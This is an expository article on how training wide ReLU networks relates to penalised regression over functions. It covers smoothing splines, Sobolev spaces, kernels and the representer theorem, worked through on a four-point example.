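# Wide neural networks as regularised regression in function space: kernels, splines and the representer theorem

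## Regression as a choice among functions

Regression estimates a function from noisy examples of its values. For example, an agronomist who has measured a field's yield at four doses of fertiliser may want a curve that predicts the yield at other doses. Classical statistics finds such a curve by penalised fitting, which picks, from all candidate functions, one that passes near the data while keeping some measure of size or roughness small. A neural network's training algorithm instead adjusts a large number of parameters step by step until the network's outputs match the data, and it need not use any measure of roughness.

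Since the late 2010s mathematicians have shown that training a very wide network often produces a function close to the solution of a penalised fitting problem. In many cases they can write the penalty down. Its form depends on the network's starting parameters and on the training method.

### Data, noise and excess risk

The data consist of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input xᵢ is a list of d numbers. Each output yᵢ is a single number that follows the model

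yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where f* is an unknown function, the regression function, and the noise terms εᵢ have mean zero. The squared loss of a prediction f(x) is (y − f(x))². Its average over the n training pairs is the training error. What matters for prediction is its average over new pairs from the same source, and there the noise separates out:

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + E[ε²].

The last term does not depend on f. *Learning Theory from First Principles* (Bach, 2025) defines the excess risk as the gap between the expected loss of f and the smallest expected loss any function can achieve. For squared loss, this gap is the first term on the right, the mean squared distance between f and f*.

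A small training error does not guarantee a small excess risk. Bach illustrates this with polynomials of degree 0 to 14, fitted to 20 points from the curve x² − ½ on [−1, 1] with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation ¼. The training error falls with every increase in degree. The error on new data falls at first and then rises, because the high-degree polynomials bend to follow the noise. A function interpolates the data if it passes through every training point, noise included.

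### Four points and three curves

Noise is not the only difficulty. Take the four points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), a data set small enough to work through by hand and the running example from here on. If f passes through all four, then so does

f(x) + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every number c. Infinitely many functions therefore fit perfectly, and between them they take every possible value at x = 1.5. Three of the fitting functions will come up again and again.

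| Curve | Formula for x from 0 to 3 | Value at x = 1.5 | Kinks between 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line joins | x up to 1, then 1 up to 2, then 3 − x | 1 | at 1 and 2 |
| Smooth curve | 1.2x − 0.2x³ up to 1, then 1 + 0.6(x − 1)(2 − x) up to 2, then the mirror image of the first piece | 1.15 | none |
| Tent | 1.5 − \|x − 1.5\| | 1.5 | at 1.5 |

The smooth curve is a cubic spline, made of cubic pieces that agree in value, slope and second derivative where they meet. All three curves have zero training error, so the data give no reason to rank one above another. Any preference comes from outside the data, such as an expectation that the physical process is gradual, which favours the smooth curve, or that it reverses abruptly once, which favours the tent.

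The "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory make this point formally. Bach proves one for two-class classification with infinitely many possible inputs. For any fixed n and any learning algorithm, there are data distributions on which the algorithm does essentially no better than coin-flipping, although a perfect rule exists. The proof spreads the inputs evenly over k points, with k far larger than n, and gives each point an arbitrary label. The n observed labels then give no information about the labels of the other points, and almost every new input is one of those points. An algorithm can therefore succeed only by assuming something about f*.

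A penalty is one way to state such an assumption. Penalised regression minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λP(f),

where P(f) measures the size or roughness of f and the number λ > 0 sets how much that counts against the fit. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches an interpolating function with the smallest P. Often P is a norm or its square. A norm is a measure of length that is zero only for the zero function, doubles when f doubles, and never gives a sum more than the total of its parts. A seminorm relaxes the condition about zero, so it may vanish on, say, every straight line.

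The oldest example in machine learning is ridge regression, where f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x) is a weighted sum of fixed features and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. If the features are x and x² and the only data point is (1, 1), every pair of weights with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 fits. The smallest such pair is (½, ½), which gives the function (x + x²)/2. If the feature x² is replaced by 10x², the model can still produce the same functions, but the smallest weights that fit now give (x + 100x²)/101, which is close to x². A penalty on weights therefore amounts to a preference among functions, and that preference depends on how the weights enter the model.

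### Kinks, weak derivatives and Sobolev spaces

Many of the penalties in this subject measure roughness through derivatives, and two of the three curves have corners where the ordinary derivative does not exist. The standard remedy is the weak derivative. A function g is the weak derivative of f on an interval if

∫ f(x)φ′(x) dx = −∫ g(x)φ(x) dx

for every smooth function φ that vanishes near the ends of the interval. For a differentiable f this is ordinary integration by parts. For other functions it serves as a definition.

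The function |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 is the usual test case. Its weak derivative is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. The value at zero does not matter, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral. The square of the derivative has integral 2, which is finite, so the derivative is square-integrable.

However, no ordinary function h is a weak second derivative, because h would have to satisfy ∫ h(x)φ(x) dx = 2φ(0) for every φ. Only a spike of total mass 2 concentrated at zero satisfies this condition.

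Suppose we round off the corner so that the slope rises evenly from −1 to +1 over an interval of width δ. The second derivative there is 2/δ, so the integral of its square is 4/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. The integral of its absolute value is 2 for every δ. A penalty on the integral of (f″)² therefore excludes kinks, whereas with a penalty on the integral of |f″| (the total variation of the slope), each kink adds a finite amount to the penalty, equal to the size of the change in slope.

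Sobolev spaces classify functions by this kind of smoothness. For a whole number s, the space H^s contains the functions that are square-integrable and whose weak derivatives up to order s are also square-integrable. On a bounded interval, |x|, the straight-line joins and the tent belong to H¹ but not to H². The smooth curve belongs to both.

The order s can also be fractional. A function f on the real line lies in H^s if the integral of (1 + ω²)^s |f̂(ω)|² over all frequencies ω is finite, where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f. A kink makes f̂ shrink like 1/ω² at high frequencies, so a kinked function that is otherwise smooth and fades to zero lies in H^s exactly when s is below 3/2. When s exceeds d/2, H^s is also a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the setting of kernel methods.

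### One hidden layer of ReLU units

The network in most of this theory has a single hidden layer:

f_θ(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)₊ + b₀, with j running from 1 to m.

Here (z)₊ means max(0, z), the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Each of the m hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias bⱼ (a constant, unrelated to statistical bias), replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by an output weight vⱼ. The width of the network is m, and θ stands for all the parameters.

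With a single input, each unit is flat on one side of the point −bⱼ/wⱼ and a sloping line on the other, so the whole network is a chain of straight segments with at most m kinks. On the interval from 0 to 3 the straight-line joins are the three-unit network

x₊ − (x − 1)₊ − (x − 2)₊

and the tent is the two-unit network x₊ − 2(x − 1.5)₊. No finite network equals the smooth curve, but wide ones come as close to it as anyone likes, since enough short segments can follow any continuous curve on a bounded interval.

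Training starts from random parameters and lowers the training error L(θ) by gradient descent, which repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small step size. As η tends to zero, the steps approach a continuous path called the gradient flow, which is often easier to analyse.

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error L. If the added term is (λ/2)‖θ‖², a gradient descent step with learning rate η becomes θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ), which shrinks every parameter by a constant factor before subtracting the gradient term.

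A wide network has far more parameters than there are data points, and many settings of θ bring the training error to zero. Gradient descent reaches one of them even without weight decay. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, call the additional properties that single out that solution "implicit bias".

### From a parameter penalty to a function penalty

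In ridge regression, the weights translate directly into functions. In the MIT lecture slides *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, Rosasco contrasts this with neural networks, where adding two parameter vectors does not add the corresponding functions and the length of the parameter vector does not define a norm on the function.

A single unit with one input and no bias shows why. For any c > 0,

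v(wx)₊ = (v/c)(cwx)₊.

The weight pairs (v, w) = (1, 1), (0.1, 10) and (0.001, 1000) all give the function x₊, but half the sum of their squares is 1, about 50 and about 500,000 respectively. The size of the parameters alone therefore doesn't measure how complicated the function is.

The remedy is to give each function the price of its cheapest parameters. Write C(θ) for the parameter penalty. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define the representation cost as

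R(f) = the smallest C(θ) over all θ with f_θ = f,

or, strictly, the infimum, since no single θ need attain it. For the lone unit, half the sum of squares after rescaling is ½(v²/c² + c²w²). This is smallest when c² = |v|/|w|, where the two weights have equal size, and the minimum is |v||w|. That number is the steepness of the line the unit draws, a property of the function and not of any particular choice of weights.

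Once R is in hand, the training problem changes its appearance. Minimising Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ))² + λC(θ) over parameters gives the same minimum value as minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

over the functions the network can produce. The fit depends on θ only through f_θ, so for each function only its cheapest parameters matter. Nothing in the definition of R refers to the data. The network and the parameter penalty fix it before the first measurement arrives.

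Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, take C to be half the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, and allow any finite width. With one input, this R is finite only for functions made of finitely many straight pieces, so it would be infinite for the smooth curve. They therefore define R(f) as the limit, as a tolerance shrinks to zero, of the smallest C(θ) among networks that stay within the tolerance of f. This brings in infinite width, because the width may grow without bound as the tolerance shrinks while C stays finite. Ongie and Parhi extend R in the same way for parametric models in general.

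They also show that, with squared loss and under a mild continuity condition, the minimum value over parameters equals the minimum value over the enlarged class of functions, and any best θ yields a best function. The converse can fail, because a smooth function can attain the minimum even though no finite network represents it exactly. Savarese and colleagues note that their one-hidden-layer network can reach the minimum with at most n + 1 units.

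The regression problem is convex over functions but not over parameters. The equivalence therefore describes the best possible θ, but does not establish whether gradient descent finds it.

R must still be worked out for particular networks and training methods, and the answers differ enough to separate the three curves. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager et al., 2019) studies one-input networks trained without weight decay. If the relative sizes of the starting weights make training change almost only the output weights, the network learns a smooth interpolating curve, which is a cubic spline when the starting values are uniformly distributed. If the hidden weights change substantially, the kinks gather at the data points and the curve tends towards straight lines joining those points.

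Savarese and colleagues prove that explicit weight decay also leads to straight-line joins, but these are not the only solution. On the four points, the tent has exactly the same penalty, and for any value between 1 and 1.5, some function with that penalty takes that value at x = 1.5. In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) include the biases bⱼ in the sum of squares, a change that many practitioners regard as a detail. The tent, which has the fewest kinks, then becomes the only minimiser, so the prediction at x = 1.5 is 1.5.

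## Smoothing splines: fitting data while penalising curvature

Of the three curves through the four points, the smooth one solves a problem much older than wide networks. With the inputs in order, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the problem is to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ∫ f″(x)² dx

over all functions f in the Sobolev space H², which excludes corners, on an interval containing the data. The solution is the cubic smoothing spline.

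The integral is roughly the energy stored in a thin elastic strip bent into the shape of f. Draughtsmen used such strips, which they called splines, to draw smooth curves through marked points. Mathematical splines date from Schoenberg's *Contributions to the Problem of Approximation of Equidistant Data by Analytic Functions* (1946), whose first part concerns "smoothing or graduation". Graduation is the actuaries' word for smoothing a table of, say, death rates. E. T. Whittaker had smoothed such tables in the early 1920s by penalising differences between neighbouring entries. In 1964 Schoenberg returned to graduation, penalising derivatives instead of differences. Reinsch published a fast algorithm and a program in *Smoothing by Spline Functions* (1967).

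### Why the minimiser is a cubic spline

A natural cubic spline with knots at the data is a cubic spline g whose pieces meet at the inputs and which is linear beyond the outermost two. Since g″ is continuous and zero on the outer lines, g satisfies the natural boundary conditions g″(x₁) = g″(xₙ) = 0. For any n values, exactly one natural cubic spline takes those values at the knots.

Now take any f in H², and let g be the natural cubic spline with the same values at the data. Their difference h = f − g is zero at every xᵢ. Integrating by parts from x₁ to xₙ,

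∫ g″h″ dx = g″(xₙ)h′(xₙ) − g″(x₁)h′(x₁) − ∫ g‴h′ dx.

The two boundary terms vanish because g″ is zero at both ends. Between neighbouring inputs g‴ is constant, so the last integral is a sum of constants times h(xᵢ₊₁) − h(xᵢ), and each of those differences is zero. Therefore ∫ g″h″ dx = 0: the second derivative of g is orthogonal to that of every function that vanishes at the data. Expanding the square of f″ = g″ + h″ leaves

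∫ f″² dx = ∫ g″² dx + ∫ h″² dx.

Replacing f by g thus leaves the residuals yᵢ − f(xᵢ) unchanged and never raises the penalty. The penalty stays equal only if h″ = 0 everywhere, which makes h a straight line with at least two zeros, so h = 0. The minimiser must therefore be a natural cubic spline. The boundary conditions follow from the minimisation, because a curve that bends beyond the last data point can be straightened there without worsening the fit.

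Holladay proved the interpolation version in 1957. Champion, Lenard and Mills (2000), in *A Variational Approach to Splines*, call the result "most surprising" because there are so many candidate functions and the minimiser is so simple. Reinsch derived the smoothing version in one terse paragraph, using the calculus of variations. Cline, in *An Expansion of the Derivation of the Spline Smoothing Theory*, redoes the derivation with ordinary calculus and linear algebra.

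The parabola x(3 − x)/2 also passes through the four points, so we can use it to check the identity. Its second derivative is −1 throughout, so its penalty on [0, 3] is 3. This equals the natural cubic spline's penalty, 2.4, plus the integrated squared difference between the two second derivatives, 0.6.

### From a function space to n equations

The theorem reduces an infinite-dimensional search to a choice of n numbers, the fitted values ŷᵢ = f(xᵢ). Write γᵢ for f″(xᵢ) and Δᵢ for the gap xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ. The second derivative of a cubic spline is linear between knots, so integrating twice and matching slopes at each inner knot gives

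(Δᵢ₋₁/6)γᵢ₋₁ + ((Δᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ)/3)γᵢ + (Δᵢ/6)γᵢ₊₁ = (ŷᵢ₊₁ − ŷᵢ)/Δᵢ − (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ₋₁)/Δᵢ₋₁.

The right-hand side is the change in slope of the straight-line joins at xᵢ. In matrix form this reads Tγ = Qᵀŷ, where T is positive definite and hence invertible, which also proves that the interpolating spline exists and is unique. The penalty equals γᵀTγ, or ŷᵀΩŷ with Ω = QT⁻¹Qᵀ. Minimising ‖y − ŷ‖² + λŷᵀΩŷ then gives the n-by-n system

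(I + λΩ)ŷ = y.

It has one solution for every λ > 0. Solving it directly would be slow, because Ω is a full matrix. Reinsch solves instead for the second derivatives, which satisfy

(T + λQᵀQ)γ = Qᵀy, with ŷ = y − λQγ.

This matrix has only five non-zero diagonals, so the work grows in proportion to n.

As λ shrinks to zero, ŷ tends to y and the curve tends to the interpolating natural spline. As λ grows, the contribution to ŷ of every component of y that Ω does not send to zero shrinks to zero. The limit satisfies Qᵀŷ = 0, meaning the slope does not change at any knot, and is the ordinary least-squares line.

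Reinsch's equations also show that the third derivative of f jumps by (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ at each xᵢ. In the elastic strip picture, a spring connects the strip to each data point and pulls with a force proportional to the residual.

### The four points

The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0) are spaced 1 apart in x, and by symmetry the second derivatives at x = 1 and x = 2 have the same value, γ. With λ = 0, the equation at x = 1 becomes (2/3 + 1/6)γ = −1, so γ = −1.2. The curve's value at x = 1.5 is 1 + 1.2/8 = 1.15, and its integrated squared second derivative is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

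For general λ the equation is (5/6 + 2λ)γ = −1, and the fitted values are s, 1 − s, 1 − s, s with s = 6λ/(5 + 12λ).

| λ | Fit at x = 0 and 3 | Fit at x = 1 and 2 | Fit at x = 1.5 | Sum of squared residuals | ∫ f″² dx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.903 | 1.024 | 0.037 | 1.561 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.647 | 0.691 | 0.498 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.526 | 0.922 | 0.004 |
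| ∞ (limit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix Ω helps explain the pattern in this table. Any four outputs at these inputs are a combination of a constant, a slope (−3, −1, 1, 3), an arch (−1, 1, 1, −1) and a zigzag (1, −3, 3, −1). The smoothing spline leaves the constant and the slope unchanged, multiplies the arch by 1/(1 + 2.4λ) and the zigzag by 1/(1 + 20λ). At λ = 0.1 it keeps about 81% of the arch but only a third of the zigzag. Smoothing therefore shrinks rough patterns more than gentle ones, much as stopping gradient descent early does. Our data are half a constant plus half an arch, so only the arch's factor appears in the table.

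The filter does not depend on y, so if we add two sets of outputs measured at the same inputs, the curve fitted to the sums is the sum of the two fitted curves. For this reason, Parhi (2022) classifies the smoothing spline as a linear method in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Radon-Domain Total Variation*.

### Which functions carry no penalty

The integral of f″² is zero only for straight lines. If the data lie on a line, the smoothing spline is that line for every λ, and adding a line's values to the y-values of any data set adds the same line to the fit. Champion and colleagues credit Schoenberg with the comparison that linear regression produces a straight line close to the points, whereas spline interpolation produces a curve that passes through the points and stays close to a straight line.

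Leaving linear trends unpenalised suits an analyst who has no view about the overall trend but expects it to change gradually. But it also makes the fit continue as a straight line beyond the data. On the four points, the interpolating spline keeps falling at slope −1.2 for all x > 3, which would be a poor forecast for most quantities that cannot go negative.

If we penalise the first derivative instead of the second, we minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ∫ f′² dx over H¹, which allows corners. The proof above carries over with one fewer integration by parts. If g is linear between neighbouring data points and constant beyond them, then g′ is constant on each interval, so ∫ g′h′ dx = 0 for every h that vanishes at the data points. The minimiser is therefore piecewise linear, with kinks at the data points. Only constants go unpenalised, so the fit tends to the mean of the yᵢ as λ grows.

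The two penalties rank the curves through the four points differently:

| Curve | Value at x = 1.5 | ∫ f′² dx | ∫ f″² dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line joins | 1 | 2 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | 1.15 | 2.184 | 2.4 |
| Parabola x(3 − x)/2 | 1.125 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Tent | 1.5 | 3 | infinite |

The tent wins under neither. It is the worst of the four on slope, and it has a corner.

In general, penalising the integral of the squared k-th derivative gives a spline of degree 2k − 1 that continues beyond the data as a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. De Boor proved the interpolation result in 1963. De Boor and Lynch (1966), in *On splines and their minimum properties*, then derived the whole family of minimum properties from one fact about Hilbert spaces. With a suitable inner product, interpolating a function f by a spline projects f orthogonally onto the n-dimensional space of splines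 with those knots. The identity for ∫ f″² above is Pythagoras's theorem for that projection.

### How much to smooth

The value of λ means little by itself. If we measured the inputs in grams instead of kilograms, we would need a λ a billion times larger to get the same curve, because multiplying the inputs by c divides ∫ f″² dx by c³.

Reinsch sets an upper bound S on the misfit instead of choosing λ, and finds the least curved function that satisfies the bound. The misfit is the sum of squared residuals, after dividing each residual by its standard deviation. For N data points, Reinsch recommends an S between N − √(2N) and N + √(2N), because noise alone would produce a misfit of about that size. Each S smaller than the misfit of the least-squares line corresponds to one value of λ.

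One of Reinsch's tests shows that an interpolating spline can follow the data closely and still be useless for estimating how the curve bends. The data were the values of sin x at every whole degree from 0 to 180, rounded to four decimals, so the only noise was rounding error. The interpolating and smoothing splines both stayed within a few hundred-thousandths of the true values on average. The true second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, but the interpolating spline's estimate of it had a typical error of 0.67, compared with 0.0042 for the smoothing spline.

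Often the standard deviation of the noise is unknown. Craven and Wahba (1979), in *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions*, estimate the amount of smoothing from the data alone. The natural idea is to leave out each point in turn, fit the rest, and pick the λ that best predicts the missing points. That seems to require n separate fits for each λ. Wahba (2000), in *An Introduction to Model Building With Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives a shortcut. If aₖₖ are the diagonal entries of A = (I + λΩ)⁻¹, the matrix that turns data into fitted values, then the average leave-one-out error is exactly

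(1/n) Σₖ ((yₖ − f(xₖ))/(1 − aₖₖ))²,

computed from the single fit to all the data. Generalised cross-validation replaces each aₖₖ by the average of them all. On our four points the resulting score is lowest in the limit λ → 0, so the method chooses interpolation, although nobody should read much into a choice based on four observations. Under a Bayesian reading λ is also a ratio between the noise variance and the variance of a random prior function. Wahba's 1990 book *Spline Models for Observational Data* became the standard statistical account of the subject.

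### Several inputs

With two inputs the usual counterpart of the curvature penalty is

J(f) = ∬ (f₁₁² + 2f₁₂² + f₂₂²) dx₁ dx₂,

where the subscripts denote second partial derivatives. J approximates the bending energy of a thin metal plate, and rotating the coordinate axes does not change it. Two aircraft engineers, Harder and Desmarais, had already used surfaces of this kind in 1972. Duchon proved in 1976 that, provided the inputs do not all lie on one line, exactly one function interpolates the data with the smallest J. This thin-plate spline has the form

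f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖² log‖x − xᵢ‖ + a linear function of x,

with Σᵢ cᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ = 0. Champion and colleagues find the form dramatic, because it is nothing like a piecewise polynomial. There are no pieces at all, only one radial bump or dip for each data point.

The cubic spline has the same structure when we write it differently. On the four points it is

f(x) = 1.8 + 0.1(|x − 1|³ + |x − 2|³ − |x|³ − |x − 3|³),

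which is 1 at x = 1 and 1.15 at x = 1.5, as before. The coefficients sum to zero, and so do their products with the inputs. These two conditions cancel the cubic and quadratic terms beyond the data and leave a straight line there, so they are the natural boundary conditions in another form. One term per data point is what the representer theorem guarantees in general.

Duchon (1977), in *Splines minimizing rotation-invariant semi-norms in Sobolev spaces*, extends the result to any number of inputs d and to derivatives of fractional order r. Up to a constant, the penalty is ∫ ‖ω‖^(2r) |f̂(ω)|² dω. The solutions, called polyharmonic splines, have a term ‖x − xᵢ‖^(2r − d) for each data point, with an extra logarithmic factor if 2r − d is even.

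| Inputs d | Order r | Term for each data point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | \|x − xᵢ\| (straight-line joins) |
| 1 | 2 | \|x − xᵢ\|³ (cubic spline) |
| 2 | 2 | ‖x − xᵢ‖² log‖x − xᵢ‖ (thin-plate spline) |
| 3 | 2 | ‖x − xᵢ‖ |
| 3 | 3 | ‖x − xᵢ‖³ |

For a fixed derivative order r, the fitted surface becomes less smooth as the number of inputs d increases. With second derivatives and three inputs, it has a cone-shaped point at each data point. With four inputs the method fails, because a narrow enough spike can reach any value with almost no penalty. A flat surface with a spike at each data point then fits the data but doesn't help predict new values. The penalty controls the function's value at individual points only if r > d/2, which is also the condition for H^r to be a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

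If r must be a whole number, the lowest order that works for ten inputs is six. A penalty on sixth derivatives leaves every polynomial of degree up to five unpenalised. Such a polynomial has 3,003 coefficients, so the problem has no unique solution with fewer than 3,003 data points. Duchon's fractional orders avoid this. Choosing r = (d + 3)/2 gives the term ‖x − xᵢ‖³ for every d and leaves unpenalised only the linear functions, which have eleven coefficients when d = 10.

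Bach (2023), in *On the relationship between multivariate splines and infinitely-wide neural networks*, obtains the same cubed distance from a layer of ReLU units with fixed random hidden weights, as the width goes to infinity. For a suitable distribution of those weights, the limiting kernel is a constant plus a multiple of x·x′ plus a multiple of ‖x − x′‖³. With one input, the corresponding squared norm of f is a multiple of ∫ f″² dx plus terms that depend only on f and f′ at the two ends of the interval.

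## Kernels and the representer theorem

The cubic spline and the thin-plate spline both consist of one fixed function per data point plus a low-degree polynomial. This form appears whenever the penalty comes from a Hilbert-space norm under which the value f(x) at each point varies continuously with f, whether or not the penalty is an integral of derivatives.

A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product ⟨f, g⟩, which generalises the dot product and defines lengths and right angles. The space must also be complete, meaning that any sequence whose terms become arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space.

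### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) of two inputs that satisfies

Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

for every finite set of points xᵢ and all numbers cᵢ. In other words, the matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is positive semi-definite. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe a kernel as a measure of similarity. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), for example, equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The inputs need not be numbers, and researchers also use kernels on strings, graphs and molecules.

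Write k(·, x) for the function we get by fixing the second input at x. A Hilbert space of functions is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) with kernel k if it contains k(·, x) for every x and

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩

for every f in the space. This is the reproducing property. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖√k(x, x), so two functions that are close in norm have close values at every point. The converse holds too: if evaluation at each point is continuous in a Hilbert space of functions, the space has a reproducing kernel.

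By the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, each kernel k has exactly one RKHS. It consists of the finite sums f = Σᵢ aᵢk(·, xᵢ), with squared norm aᵀKa where Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the limits of all Cauchy sequences of such sums in this norm.

The kernel min(x, x′) on the interval [0, 3] is simple enough to check by hand. Take the functions in H¹ with f(0) = 0 and the inner product ∫ f′g′ du. The function k(·, x) rises with slope 1 up to x and is flat afterwards, so

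⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = ∫₀ˣ f′(u) du = f(x).

The squared norm is therefore ∫ f′² du, the slope penalty whose minimisers are piecewise linear.

### Squared weights on fixed features

Ridge regression leads to the same norms. Let f_w(x) = Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ(x) be a weighted sum of fixed features, with parameter penalty ‖w‖². Define

k(x, x′) = Σⱼ φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′).

The function k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) is a kernel because Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ). The representation cost of f, the smallest ‖w‖² that produces it, is its squared norm in the RKHS of k.

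To see why, we can split w into a part that is a combination of the feature vectors φ(x), or a limit of such combinations, and a part orthogonal to all of them. Since f_w(x) = w·φ(x), the orthogonal part adds to the penalty without changing the function, so it is zero in the w with the smallest norm. If this w is a finite combination Σᵢ aᵢφ(xᵢ), then f_w = Σᵢ aᵢk(·, xᵢ) and ‖w‖² = aᵀKa, which is the squared RKHS norm of f_w. The result for all other functions follows by taking limits.

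In the earlier ridge example, the features x and x² give the kernel xx′ + x²x′², and replacing x² by 10x² changes it to xx′ + 100x²x′². The RKHSs of the two kernels contain the same functions but have different norms. For either kernel, the smallest-norm function through (1, 1) is k(x, 1)/k(1, 1).

The features can also form a continuum. For example, we can use one step function for each position u between 0 and 3, equal to 1 for x > u and 0 otherwise. Then f(x) = ∫ w(u)·1[x > u] du, so w = f′ and the penalty ∫ w² du becomes ∫ f′² du. If we use the ReLU functions (x − u)₊ instead, then w = f″ and the penalty becomes ∫ f″² du.

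Ongie and Parhi obtain the RKHS norm from a different parametrisation, with any number of coefficients aᵢ and centres xᵢ and the penalty Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). If k(·, x) changes at a bounded rate as x moves, the extended representation cost is ‖f‖² for every f in the RKHS and infinite for every other Lipschitz function (one whose rate of change is bounded).

### The norm in terms of eigenvalues

A second description of the norm shows which functions it makes expensive. Suppose the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, k is continuous, and ν is a probability distribution that covers the whole region. Consider the operation that turns f into the function ∫ k(x, x′)f(x′) dν(x′). It has eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, …, which it merely multiplies by numbers μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … > 0, and these eigenfunctions are orthonormal: ∫ eᵢeⱼ dν is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Mercer's theorem states that

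k(x, x′) = Σᵢ μᵢeᵢ(x)eᵢ(x′).

The functions √μᵢ·eᵢ are therefore a set of features for k. To produce f = Σᵢ cᵢeᵢ from them, the weight on feature i must be cᵢ/√μᵢ, so

‖f‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/μᵢ.

The RKHS consists of the functions for which this sum is finite. A component with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the sum for its size, because producing it takes a large weight on a small feature.

For the kernel min(x, x′) on [0, 1] with uniformly distributed inputs, Kanagawa and colleagues give eᵢ(x) = √2 sin((i − ½)πx) and μᵢ = 1/((i − ½)²π²). A coefficient of 1 on the first eigenfunction adds about 2.5 to the squared norm, compared with about 22 for the second and 891 for the tenth. A different input distribution ν would change the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues but not the norm.

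The faster the eigenvalues fall, the smoother the functions in the RKHS usually are. The Matérn kernels have a parameter α that controls this. With α = ½ the kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), also known as the Laplace kernel, and with α = 3/2 it is

(1 + √3‖x − x′‖/h) exp(−√3‖x − x′‖/h).

For d-dimensional inputs, the RKHS of a Matérn kernel contains the same functions as the Sobolev space of order α + d/2, and its norm lies between two constant multiples of the Sobolev norm. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any inverse power of i, and its RKHS contains only infinitely differentiable functions. None of our three curves belongs to it, since even the cubic spline has a discontinuous third derivative.

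### The representer theorem

Let H be the RKHS of k, and consider the problem of minimising

L(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + Ω(‖f‖)

over all f in H, where L is any function of the n predictions and Ω is strictly increasing. The representer theorem states that every minimiser has the form

f = Σᵢ aᵢk(·, xᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

For the proof, let S be the set of all such sums. It has dimension at most n, so any f in H splits into f = g + h, with g in S and h orthogonal to S. The reproducing property gives h(xᵢ) = ⟨h, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0 at every data point, so f and g make the same predictions there and have the same value of L. But ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖h‖², so if h is not zero, g has a smaller penalty and f is not a minimiser.

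The tent shows the split in action for the kernel min(x, x′). It equals the straight-line joins plus a small tent of height ½ that stands between x = 1 and x = 2 and is zero at all four data points. The squared norms are 3 for the tent, 2 for the joins and 1 for the small tent. As a sum of kernel functions, the joins are

min(x, 1) + min(x, 2) − min(x, 3),

with one term for each data point except x = 0, where k(·, 0) is the zero function.

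Kimeldorf and Wahba published the squared-loss case in 1970, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola extended it to general losses in 2001. The theorem describes the minimisers but does not guarantee that any exist. Ongie and Parhi prove existence for Lipschitz kernels, provided that L is lower semicontinuous, grows without bound as the predictions do, and allows the objective to take a finite value. If K is also invertible, they show that with the penalty λ‖f‖² the problem reduces to minimising L(Ka) + λaᵀKa over the n coefficients.

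### What each premise contributes

The proof writes f(xᵢ) as an inner product, which requires point evaluation to be continuous. Point evaluation is not continuous under the penalty ∫ f² dx. Spikes at the data points can fit the data with a penalty that approaches zero as they narrow, as they can under the second-derivative penalty for functions of four inputs. A continuous function has zero penalty only if it is zero everywhere, so the regression problem has no continuous solution unless every yᵢ is zero.

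If λ = 0, there is no penalty and every interpolating function is a minimiser. Functions without the stated form can also be minimisers when Ω is flat over some range. Suppose Ω is zero for ‖f‖² ≤ 3 and infinite above that. With the kernel min(x, x′), the tent is then as good as the straight-line joins, although it is not a sum of kernel functions centred at the data. Discarding h still never makes the objective worse, so if there is a minimiser, at least one has the stated form.

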